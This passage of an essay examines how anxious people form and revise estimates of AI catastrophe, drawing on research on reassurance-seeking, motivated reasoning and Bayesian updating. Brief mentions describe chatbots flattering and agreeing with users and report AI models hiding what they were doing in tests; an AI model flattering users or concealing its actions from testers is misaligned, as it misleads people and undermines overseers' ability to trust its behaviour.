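Then he sees the article again, in a different newspaper with a new headline, and recalculates. If he does this forty times, his odds rise by a factor of 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, and his estimate reaches 65%. That would be correct if he had forty independent pieces of evidence, but he has only one. If he made the same mistake with forty copies of an equally weak reassuring article, his estimate would fall below 0.1%.

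Few people do this arithmetic, but anyone who consults their feelings after each headline is doing a rough version of it. Their estimate may also reflect their mood, as Carlsmith found with his own. So a worried person who recalculates five times a day will see their estimate change even when nothing has happened, and each change will seem to need an explanation.

### Asking a chatbot for the odds

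Chatbots have made reassurance much easier to get. For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI from an online forum for people with OCD. In 35 posts, people described obsessions about AI, and 16 of those concerned existential fears, including that AI would destroy the world. In 31 posts, people described using AI for compulsions, mostly to get reassurance. One person said a search engine would reassure them too, but ChatGPT could get into the specifics. Another was pleased to have stopped annoying their friends. Barkhuff chose the posts by keyword and was the only person to classify them, so the counts don't show how common any of this is.

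A friend who is asked the same question repeatedly will eventually object. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that chatbots usually don't object, answer instantly and tend to agree with the user, which deprives patients of the delay and doubt they need to learn from. Golden and Aboujaoude make a similar argument about avoidance. Both arguments are proposals, and Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with this kind of learning.

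*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes the closest case to a person asking for p(doom). Its subject, called Hailey, was a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. While waiting to hear from graduate schools, she kept asking ChatGPT to predict whether she would get in. Asking made her more distressed, and she found it hard to stop. She knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked, "Are you just saying that?" She found answers more credible when they opened with a warning that they would be hard to read.

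A frightened person could make the same mistake about AI and trust a gloomy estimate because it is gloomy. But we can't tell from Hailey's case alone whether ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. For those adolescents, heavy use looks more like a result of distress than a cause.

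Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor way to estimate a probability, whatever it does to anxiety. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot five times, rewording the question each time, and gets 12%, 8%, 10%, 9% and 5%. She stops at 5% because it feels right. But the five answers average 8.8%, and the chatbot had no more information about AI on the fifth attempt than on the first. In a darker mood, she might have kept the 12% and dismissed the later answers as flattery.

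### Telling checking from updating

Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how a person knew when to stop using a chatbot. Someone using it for a task stops when the task is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when they feel a certain way, like the woman who stopped at 5%. People can ask the same question about reading the news, and also whether they planned when to read it or picked up the phone because they were frightened.

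It also matters whether the information could change a decision. Suppose the father would cancel his monthly donation if his estimate fell below 1% and volunteer for a campaign if it rose above 10%. Moving from 4% to 10% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 2.7, and moving down to 1% would take a factor of about one quarter. Very few articles are that informative. Several weaker ones could add up to it, so it makes more sense to review them together every few months than to look at his phone at three in the morning.

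Failing one of these tests can be harmless. Many people read about AI out of interest, with no decision in mind, and stop easily when they have something else to do. Being unable to stop is more worrying. None of the tests shows whether the resulting estimate is accurate, because how well people control their reading doesn't determine how good their evidence is or how well they judge it.

### A schedule for a worried reader

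Suppose the father now looks for news about AI thirty times a day. He could cut down like this:

| When | News about AI | Questions to chatbots | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 20 minutes at 6 p.m. each day | One a day, with no follow-up or rewording | Leaves it at 4% |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | 20 minutes on Mondays and Thursdays | One a week | Leaves it at 4% |
| From week 5 | 30 minutes on Sunday afternoons | None about the odds of doom | Leaves it at 4% |
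| One Sunday every three months | An hour, with his notes | Only to find documents | Reviews it once and writes down why |

When he wants to check at another time, he writes down his question and what he expects to happen if he waits, such as "I won't sleep at all." The next morning he notes how he actually slept. On Sunday he goes through the questions and marks any whose answer would have changed what he does. If something looks big enough to move his estimate past 1% or 10%, he reviews the estimate that Sunday instead of waiting for the quarter to end.

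The schedule starts gradually because Halldorsson and Salkovskis liken suddenly withholding reassurance from someone with OCD to turning off the water on a person who washes compulsively. Zaboski and colleagues propose similar steps for chatbots, beginning with asking a single question and not rewording it, but nobody has tested those steps or this schedule.

Some indirect evidence supports cutting down instead of giving up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports a German trial in which some people stopped using their phones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups became less anxious, but four months later the benefit had lasted better among those who had only cut down. However, participants reported their own phone use, and people are bad at doing this accurately. Limits alone may also not be enough. In the studies reviewed in *The Impact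 of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, therapy-based programmes improved well-being more often than restriction alone did, although 22 of the 23 studies were of low quality.

If the father stops asking chatbots, he will probably seek reassurance in other ways, such as asking his wife or rereading his own notes. The schedule can also become a ritual if he keeps checking that he is following it properly. Someone who has tried several times to cut down and failed, or who checks for hours a day, would do better with a therapist trained in exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD. Most people who read too much about AI don't have OCD, and the content writer never said that she did.

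### But AI news does change quickly

The right interval between news checks depends on how quickly a person's decisions change, and most people's change slowly, even though a week is a long time in AI. If the father had been following his schedule in September 2026, he would have read nothing between Sunday the 6th and Sunday the 13th. He would have learned about Jacob Coxon's resignation five days late and Evan Hubinger's estimate four days late, and missed nearly all the reposts, but his monthly payment would have gone out as usual.

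Early in the pandemic, people needed to follow the news because the rules on masks and meetings could change overnight. Even then, avoiding the news helped people's well-being slightly more than it hurt it, according to a Dutch survey cited in *The up-down-up pandemic news experience*. By contrast, most people seldom need to act on news about AI by the next day. Some do need it daily, such as an official drafting rules for AI companies or an engineer about to release a model, but they can usually say what they need it for.

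The speed of AI progress is a better argument against giving up the news altogether. In August 2023, someone replying to the content writer suggested that she pay for GPT-4, then the best public model, because she would soon run into its embarrassing failures. That was reasonable advice at the time, but anyone who took comfort from those failures and never looked again would now have a badly outdated idea of what AI can do.

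## Do hope and fear distort people's risk estimates?

One ordinary way hope can shape beliefs is that people stop looking at the evidence once they like the answer. Someone who laughed at GPT-4's real blunders in 2023, felt better and never looked again could have done so without lying to themselves. Fear can shape beliefs too, so a person who distrusts their hope has no reason to trust their fear instead.

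### How a wish becomes a belief

In the standard review of motivated reasoning, published in 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a reasonable-looking case for it. Wanting a conclusion therefore influences belief by affecting which evidence people look for, how strictly they judge it and when they decide they have seen enough.

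A man who wants to feel calmer might search for "why AI won't kill us" where a neutral person would search for "how likely is AI to kill us". Everything he finds may be true, even though his search was one-sided. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people also judge claims by uneven standards. They ask "Can I believe it?" about claims they like and "Must I believe it?" about claims they dislike. They can nearly always find some support for the claims they like and a flaw in the ones they don't.

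Uneven standards can have a large effect even when nobody ignores anything. Suppose two people both put the chance of doom at 10% and then read the same ten articles, five alarming and five reassuring. Each alarming article deserves a Bayes factor of 3 and each reassuring one a factor of 1/3, so the articles cancel out and both readers should stay at 10%. The hopeful reader finds some fault with every alarming article and counts it as half as strong, with a factor of 1.5. His odds fall by a factor of

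(3 / 1.5)⁵ = 32

and he ends at 0.3%. The fearful reader is equally hard on the reassuring articles, and she ends at 78%. Both could defend each of their ten judgements.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed how people's wishes affect when they stop waiting for more evidence. They gave people a sham medical test, a strip of paper that never changed colour. People who believed an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer to accept the result than people who believed it meant good news.

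### How strong is the evidence for wishful thinking?

In the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. This may reflect desirability bias, which means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one doesn't. But some voters may have backed a candidate because they expected him to win. To show that the wish causes the belief, researchers have to control which outcome each person wants. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, searched for experiments that did this and found only 17 reports.

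Most of the experiments used cards. In the earliest, from 1951, children drew from packs after learning how many of the cards were pictures. When only one card in ten was a picture, nearly half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was similar but weaker in adults. Across 12 groups of adults, wanting a card multiplied the odds of people predicting it by 2.26. For example, if 40% of people would predict a card they didn't want, about 60% would predict it if they did.

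The effect disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability instead of a prediction. Across nine groups, wanting an outcome raised its estimated likelihood by only 0.01 standard deviations. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* suggests that people often judge the chances realistically, but when they have to guess, they guess in the direction they would like. A person who says "We'll be fine" may be guessing in this way and still think there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe.

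Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu provided many of the negative results. When they asked people for the chance of drawing a particular colour at random, offering a prize for that colour either made no difference or made people slightly pessimistic. They then tried less mechanical questions, such as which of two firms would win a contract. Asking people to imagine that they owned shares in one firm had no effect. Promising a real lottery ticket for one outcome raised its estimated chances a little, but a similar promise had no effect on stock market forecasts, perhaps because Bar-Hillel and Budescu also offered a prize for accuracy.

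For questions of this more realistic kind, Krizan and Windschitl found an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, based on only 409 people and on experiments with inconsistent results. In one of their own experiments, people overestimated a teammate's chances of winning easy trivia rounds and underestimated them for hard ones, such as baroque music. Wanting the teammate to win evidently made people focus on the teammate's strengths and weaknesses and forget that the opponent faced the same questions.

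Later work has given the idea more support. *Not by desire alone* cites experiments that found the bias when researchers assigned people's wishes at random, and others that found it when people could earn $50 for an unbiased answer. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) give a reason to think knowledge may not remove it. Experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but it also gives them more material to justify the forecast they prefer. An AI engineer could therefore know far more than a bus driver about which systems are dangerous and be just as hopeful overall.

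### Do people learn more from good news?

Tali Sharot and her colleagues ask people how likely they are to suffer various misfortunes, such as burglary, tell them how common each misfortune is, and ask again. In a 2011 study and many later ones, information that was better than people had expected changed their estimates more than information that was worse.

Shah and colleagues objected in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the method can make unbiased people look biased. Suppose a woman knows that her odds of being burgled are twice the average person's, and she believes that the average person's risk is 30%. She should put her own risk at 46%. If she learns that the average is 20%, her estimate should fall 13 points to 33%. If she learns that it is 40%, her estimate should rise 11 points to 57%. She would be treating both pieces of news alike, but a researcher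 who compared the two changes would conclude that she favours good news.

Sharot's side has answered its critics at length. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* finds faults in the critics' experiments. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compares real participants with simulated ideal reasoners who had the same starting beliefs, and reports that only the real ones learned more from good news than from bad. If the pattern were a statistical artifact, it should also appear for events that people neither want nor fear. A 2022 critique reported that it did, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failed attempt to repeat that result. The bias probably exists, though it may be smaller than the early studies implied.

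The tendency to update more on good news than on bad may also be weaker for a danger that everyone shares. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), people who were asked about risks in the population as a whole still changed their estimates more after good news, but their prior beliefs could account for the difference. Extinction is a shared risk of this kind, since nobody can hope to fare better than anyone else.

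Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 604 people learned slightly more (0.16 standard deviations) from good news than from bad. About 47% gave more weight to good news and 33% to bad. Those who gave more weight to good news did a little less for the environment over the following four weeks, though the bias explained only about 1% of the variation in behaviour.

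### The shock experiments

In most laboratory studies of wishful thinking, people hope for a prize. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) instead threatened participants with something unpleasant, so their setup is the closest to the situation of someone who fears AI.

In the first of their five experiments, 60 people at a University of Amsterdam laboratory wore an electrode on one wrist. The experimenters adjusted the current until each person rated the shock between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. In each of 216 rounds, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants said whether the stripes leaned left or right and how sure they were. They knew beforehand which direction was dangerous. If the stripes leaned that way, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers did not affect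 the shock, and they could earn money for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patches correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Because the dangerous direction kept changing, a general habit of answering "left" can't explain the difference. Their stated confidence shifted too, since half of the patches were dangerous but on average people put the chance of danger at 48.6%. This error is small, but an error in people's probability estimates had not appeared in the card experiments.

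The next three experiments were online and used monetary losses instead of shocks. Participants' accuracy was about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points higher for safe patterns than for dangerous ones. Across all four experiments, the 1,114 participants judged 78.1% of the safe patterns correctly and 69.8% of the dangerous ones.

Ambiguity made the bias worse in every experiment. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2 points for the patches easiest to read and 8 for the hardest.

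Paying people more for accuracy did not significantly change the bias, whether the reward rose from €1 to €20 in the shock experiment or from 10p to £8 in the next one. People did try harder for the larger rewards, taking longer to answer and reporting that they concentrated more. But they had seen the patch for only a fraction of a second, so thinking longer could not give them more information about it.

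In the fourth experiment, participants could use extra effort to improve their accuracy. They had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was long enough to count them. Among the people who sometimes counted, a bigger reward reduced the bias. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed hardly any bias. Wanting to be accurate helped only when it led people to get better evidence.

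The threat of loss seems to affect people's estimates. In the last experiment, 600 people played for identical sums, but half started with £16 and could lose it in steps of 50p, while the others started with nothing and could gain it. Those facing losses leaned about 14 points towards believing they were safe. Those hoping for gains leaned about 5 points towards pessimism, possibly because a correct pessimistic answer still earned them something. In earlier experiments, people who felt more anxious about losing money also tended to be more wishful, although the link was weak. Some participants consistently saw danger that wasn't there.

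Judging a striped patch is very different from judging an argument about superintelligence, and these dangers were over in eight seconds. Engelmann and colleagues themselves warn against applying the size of their effects elsewhere. But they did find that dreading an outcome can make people less likely to recognize that it is coming, even when their only gain from missing it is a few seconds of comfort.

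### Comfort now, worse decisions later

The economists Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) ask in *Optimal Expectations* whether such comfort could be worth having. They assume that people feel better or worse today because of what they expect tomorrow. A hopeful belief therefore feels good at once, and the harm comes later, when the person acts on it. In their model, people hold whichever beliefs give them the highest average well-being over their lives. They make this trade-off unconsciously, so they don't know that their beliefs are biased.

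According to the model, most people will be a little too optimistic, because small errors do little harm. Suppose a woman gains 4 units of comfort for every percentage point she takes off her p(doom), and the harm from acting on the wrong estimate is the square of the number of points she takes off.

| Points taken off | Comfort | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
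| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Her best choice is to lower her estimate by two points. If the estimate affected so few of her decisions that lowering it did only a quarter as much harm, the best reduction would be eight points, which would turn an honest 10% into 2%. For an engineer whose mistakes did four times as much harm as hers, it would be half a point. The model therefore predicts the most self-deception among people whose estimates hardly affect what they do, and most people who worry about AI are in that position.

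The shock experiments count against a literal version of this. If people weighed comfort against accuracy, they should have been less wishful when accuracy paid £8 than when it paid 10p, but they weren't. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception is closer to a reflex, which takes no effort until the evidence becomes too clear to misread.

The stakes are far higher for people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes death about 20 years later. It has no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and a blood test costing a few hundred dollars can show whether they do. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk who hadn't taken the test. Only about 7% took it over ten years.

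At each visit, a clinician examined the participants for early signs of the disease but didn't tell them the result. The participants rated their own chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. Among untested people whose signs left the clinician more than 99% certain, the average answer was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

They also planned as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as people without the gene, though one would expect a rate in between. Oster and colleagues argue that the model predicts this, because an untested person can go on believing they are healthy and live accordingly, whereas a positive test would end that belief.

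Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, raised the serious objection that the disease damages parts of the brain people need to notice their own symptoms. Patients who badly overrate their own abilities can still judge other people's accurately. The people with the most visible signs were also the most likely to say they had no chance of carrying the gene. This is the opposite of what the model predicts, but impaired awareness could explain it.

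For healthy people, the more useful figure may therefore come from participants with few signs, who put their chance at about 40% when it was roughly 50%. Some of that gap may have been reasonable, because the risk falls as a person ages without symptoms. A bias of ten points or less is still large enough to matter to someone deciding whether to have children, but it is much smaller than the gap between 52% and 99%. People at risk of Huntington disease also know they are avoiding an available blood test, whereas no comparable test could disprove a comforting belief about AI catastrophe.

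### How fear raises an estimate

Brunnermeier and Parker can explain why people are too hopeful, but not why they would exaggerate a danger and lie awake over it. Experiments on mood help explain the exaggeration. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people short newspaper-style accounts of a death and asked how common various causes of death were. The accounts raised people's estimates for all the causes, including those unrelated to the story. A sad story without a death had much the same effect, and a happy story lowered the estimates. People in a worse mood saw the world as more dangerous, though they had learned nothing about how common these deaths were.

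Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people gave more pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people, much like happy people, gave optimistic ones. They argued that anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, whereas fear comes with neither. Two people could therefore move their estimates of extinction in opposite directions after reading the same sentence in Evan Hubinger's September 2026 post, if it terrified one and made the other furious with Anthropic.

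Anxious people may also treat their fear as evidence of danger. Arnoud Arntz, Michael Rauner and Marcel van den Hout tested this in 1995 by asking people to rate the danger in short imagined scenes. Some scenes contained a real threat, and some described the person in them as feeling anxious. People without an anxiety disorder based their ratings on the real threat, while patients with anxiety disorders also rated a scene as more dangerous when it mentioned anxiety.

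When the father wakes at three in the morning with his heart pounding, his fear has some value as evidence, because it may reflect things he has read and half forgotten. But he already used those things to arrive at his 4% estimate. If he now raises it because he is afraid, he counts them twice, and the higher estimate will probably make him more afraid.

Fear can also correct people's tendency to learn more from good news than from bad. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found that this tendency vanished when people felt threatened, both in a laboratory and among firefighters on duty. The people who became more anxious got better at taking in bad news. Low mood may have a similar effect. In a small comparison cited by *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, 15 patients with depression took more account of bad news than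 14 healthy people did. A person who had been dismissing every warning about AI might therefore have reached a more accurate estimate in the frightening week of Jacob Coxon's resignation than in the calm months before it.

This seems to contradict the shock experiments, in which a threat made people more wishful. One difference is that Engelmann's participants had to judge the thing that threatened them, so seeing a safe pattern brought immediate relief. Garrett's participants judged other misfortunes while they felt under threat, so a hopeful answer did nothing to remove the threat. Fear of AI might make a person misread an ambiguous report about AI as reassuring, and also make them more receptive to warnings about other dangers.

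People sometimes have reasons to prefer a gloomy estimate. Some expect the worst so that they won't be disappointed, and Engelmann's participants who described themselves this way tended to be slightly less wishful. Pessimism can also impress others. In a study from the 1980s, Teresa Amabile found that readers thought the writer of a harsh book review was more intelligent, though less likeable, than the writer of a kind one. Among friends who take AI risk seriously, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% may seem to have faced the facts, while someone who says 2% has to explain why, and the reverse would be true at an AI company's sales conference. People in either setting may come to believe the estimate that is easier to say there, which would be motivated reasoning just as much as when someone lowers their estimate to feel less afraid.

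### What this predicts for estimates of AI risk

These biases are probably strong in estimates of AI catastrophe. Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that events will soon check a forecast. A football fan who is sure of victory may be proved wrong the same afternoon. Someone who gives AI doom a 0.1% chance will never have to admit a mistake, because nobody would survive the catastrophe. Someone who gives it 90% can keep saying for decades that it just hasn't happened yet.

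The evidence on AI catastrophe is also ambiguous, and ambiguity made wishful thinking worse in the shock experiments. Much of the evidence resembles the striped patch, because thinking longer about a question such as whether future AI will want power doesn't make the answer clearer. Other parts are more like the dots, because anyone can look up which outcome an estimate was for, how many years it covered and how many people answered the survey. An honest effort is most likely to reduce bias on these checkable points.

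The experiments don't show which way a given person will err. Their effects were also mostly small, at a few percentage points or a fifth of a standard deviation. But people who follow AI closely make hundreds of small judgements about what to read and whom to trust, and a modest bias in a consistent direction can shift an estimate a long way, as in the earlier example of the ten articles.

None of these experiments asked about AI, so applying their results to AI risk is an inference from studies of cards, shocks, burglaries and disease. Researchers could test the effect of fear directly, without much difficulty, by showing half the participants a frightening film about something unrelated, such as a shipwreck, and then asking everyone to estimate the chance of extinction from AI. To test hope, they could give some participants shares in an AI company before asking. If either group's estimates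 differed from those of people who had seen no film and owned no shares, the difference could not come from anything they had learned about AI.

Smith's essay *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* (2026) describes what this process may look like from the inside. Smith was working on a book about AI and human extinction, for which a risk analyst had calculated a 12.8% chance of extinction by 2070. In December 2025 he was deeply depressed, and every new piece of evidence seemed more damning than the last. About two months later he began to feel hopeful, and it bothered him that there was "nothing specific" he could point to. He read the sceptics properly only afterwards, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on how slowly societies adopt new technology, and researchers who think alignment may be possible. He remarks that "anything that floats looks appealing" to someone watching the sea rise,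 and admits that he may have chosen to find hope in what he read.

Smith's feeling came before his reasons, as one would expect of motivated reasoning. But most of what he read had been available for a year, and he had missed it while he was miserable, so his view in December may have been the distorted one. His reading could have corrected one bias, introduced another, or both. Smith still wants AI companies to pause or stop, and he doesn't say whether his estimate of extinction has changed.

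## How can honest recalibration be told from motivated reassurance?

Smith wanted AI to be less dangerous and then found reasons to think it might be. That order is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that he reasoned badly. A woman who finds a lump in her breast hopes desperately that it is harmless, but her hope doesn't make the biopsy less accurate. She has chosen a test that will show cancer if she has it.

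People who revise their p(doom) can judge the change by asking whether their process could have produced the opposite answer, and whether they would have accepted it. Wanting relief is a reason to check the work twice, but it doesn't make the new estimate wrong.

### Two ways from 50% to 10%

Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2036. She is sleeping badly and would love to believe the chance is lower. She writes down her reasons for the estimate, then spends a few weekends checking them and reading people who disagree with one another.

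| What she finds | Bayes factor | Odds of extinction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting point | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three alarming articles, each of which had doubled her odds, all reported the same post, so she removes two | 1/4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A sceptic has a good argument that killing everyone would be very hard | 1/3 | 1 to 12 | 7.7% |
| Researchers report that AI models hid what they were doing in tests | 4/3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

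She gets most of the relief she wanted, but the last thing she read raised her estimate and she let it.

Suppose the same teacher decides that she can't face another week at 50%. She searches for reasons not to worry and finds two sceptical essays. She gives each a Bayes factor of 1/3, which takes her odds to 1 to 9, or 10%, and she stops there. She has seen the headline about models hiding what they do but doesn't open the article, reasoning that AI companies like to make their products sound powerful. The two essays make the same argument, so she counts it twice, and she never discovers that she had counted the alarming post three times.

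Her estimate fits the evidence available to her only because her mistakes happen to cancel out. If a new warning warrants a Bayes factor of 3, the teacher who checked her reasons will move from 10% to 25%, while the one who went looking for comfort will probably find a reason to stay at 10%.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory limits how much reassurance anyone can expect in advance. Let *H* be the claim that AI will cause extinction by some date, and *E* a piece of news that may or may not arrive. If *H* is true, it is true either with the news or without it, so

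P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*)

A person's estimate today should equal the average of the two estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007).

Suppose a man's estimate is 10%, and he thinks there is a 30% chance of news that would raise it to 20%. If *x* is his estimate when the news doesn't come, then

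0.10 = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70*x*

which makes *x* about 5.7%. If he intends to stay at 10% when nothing happens, his average future estimate is 13%, and he should already be at 13%.

Someone who expects to feel safer whatever they read makes the opposite mistake. If a woman who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% is sure that an evening of reading sceptics will lower her estimate to about 6%, then either she already has good reason to believe 6%, or she expects the reading to mislead her.

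Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee criticised their accusers for treating a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. A pessimist about AI may similarly say that models that misbehave in tests are dangerous and models that behave well are hiding something. An optimist may say that a model that fails at a task is too stupid to hurt anyone and one that succeeds is a useful tool. If bad behaviour raises an estimate of the risk, good behaviour has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly if a dangerous model would probably behave well too.

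The rule applies only to the average change. People can often predict which way they will move, as Carlsmith points out in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. The man at 10% has a 70% chance of being reassured, but the less likely bad news would move him further. Carlsmith also gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace, of someone who should expect to become more worried about an outcome that probably won't happen. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. They will probably reach that point and see no sign, and should then put their chance of dying at 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe may be in a similar position.

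Still, Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, and the same arithmetic applies to relief. The teacher initially put the chance of survival at 50%. If *q* is the probability she gives to ending up at 90% or higher, then 0.9*q* can't exceed 0.5, so *q* is at most 56%. If she was nearly certain on Sunday night that her estimate of catastrophe would be down to 10% by bedtime, she wasn't planning to follow the evidence.

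There is an exception when fear has distorted the estimate. Suppose a man knows that his figure always jumps at three in the morning and falls again after breakfast. At night, he can predict the fall because the figure is too high. If he trusts his morning judgement more, he should lower it straight away. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people with a phobia of flying, who know they will think a crash more likely once they are on board but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand.

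### Can people choose reassuring evidence?

Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that people can't easily get around this rule by reading only one side, at least if they reason well and remember what they are doing. He imagines choosing between a creationist book and a biology textbook. A reader expects the creationist book to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, and should have allowed for them. The book gives the reader new evidence against evolution only if its facts are more awkward than expected. If they are less awkward, the reader should become more confident in evolution.

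A person who picks up an essay called "Why AI won't kill us" knows it will argue that AI is safe. They should ask whether its arguments are better than they expected from a clever person trying to reassure them. If the arguments are rather weak, that is a reason to be slightly more worried.

Salow allows that people can still mislead themselves by forgetting how they chose their evidence, or by exploiting a known weakness in their reasoning, such as trusting an argument more when it appears in an attractive font. Since selective reading evidently does calm people, it probably works in one of these ways. Noting why one chose each source is an easy way to guard against forgetting.

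More surprisingly, it can be honest to stop reading once one feels better. Suppose a woman at 10% decides to follow the evidence until her estimate falls to 5% or she learns for certain that doom is coming. If the evidence arrives in small pieces and would eventually settle the matter, her chance *s* of reaching 5% must satisfy

0.05*s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.10

so *s* is about 95%. She will very probably get the comfort she wants, without deceiving herself, because she accepts a 5% chance of learning the worst. It would be dishonest to follow the same plan but give up whenever the estimate started to rise.

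### What a swinging estimate reveals

Some people swing between panic and relief rather than settling on a comforting figure. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin developed a test for such swings that doesn't require knowing what the person read or should have concluded.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" measures a belief's movement by adding up the squares of its changes. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when a person is certain. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. People should change their minds because they are learning something, so on average they should become more certain as they do.

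The result follows from the conservation rule. When a belief moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Before the news arrives, 2*p* − 1 is fixed and the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero, so the whole expression also has an expected value of zero. In the earlier example, where the man's 10% became either 20% or 5.7%, the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are both about 0.0043.

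Now suppose a reader's estimate goes from 10% to 40% after an alarming thread, down to 5% after a soothing podcast, and up to 30% after a bad night. The movement is

0.30² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.275

Her uncertainty rose by 0.12, from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 at the start to 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 at the end. She changed her mind a great deal and ended up less certain, which suggests that she over-reacted to what she read.

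This much movement can't prove that her reasoning was flawed, because the equality holds only on average. Someone who reasons perfectly could get strong bad news, then strong good news, then more bad news. By the simplest of Augenblick and Rabin's limits, a perfect reasoner who starts at 10% could move this much up to a third of the time. Under their tighter limit, rejecting perfect reasoning with 95% confidence from a single history that starts at 10% requires movement of more than 1.64, about six times hers. They also have a more powerful test that combines many changes, but they recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take her about eleven weeks like this one.

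Even practised forecasters over-react a little. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their estimates moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose estimates moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so a reader whose estimate of AI risk swings widely may recognise the habit from other topics. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If this holds for AI, people's estimates will move too much in response to minor headlines and too little in response to important evidence.

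The movement test is poor at catching the kind of self-deception that most resembles coping. A person who talks himself down from 50% to 10% in four equal steps has a total movement of only 0.04, while his uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single history of small movements, even one that may look too smooth, can't rule out honest reasoning. For example, an observer who thinks a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe should become slightly more confident of a win each day without one.

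The teacher's overall change from 50% to 10% is even harder to fault. Her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both 0.16. They would be equal wherever she ended up, because she started at 50%, where 2*p* − 1 is zero. If she recorded only her first and last estimates, she would pass whether she had checked her reasons or looked for comfort.

### Checks that look at the reasoning

People who want to know whether they are fooling themselves therefore have to look at how they treated the evidence. The easiest check is to take the objection they used to reject an alarming argument and apply it to a reassuring one. If the teacher ignores AI companies' warnings because fear helps sell their products, she should also be wary when they say their products are safe, since that claim helps sell them too. If she dismisses one forecaster for past mistakes, she should look up the mistakes of the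 forecaster she likes.

Pessimists need this check as much as optimists do. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person in 2018 who would accept experimental results as a reason for concern but only purely theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. Under that standard, experiments could raise the person's estimate but never lower it.

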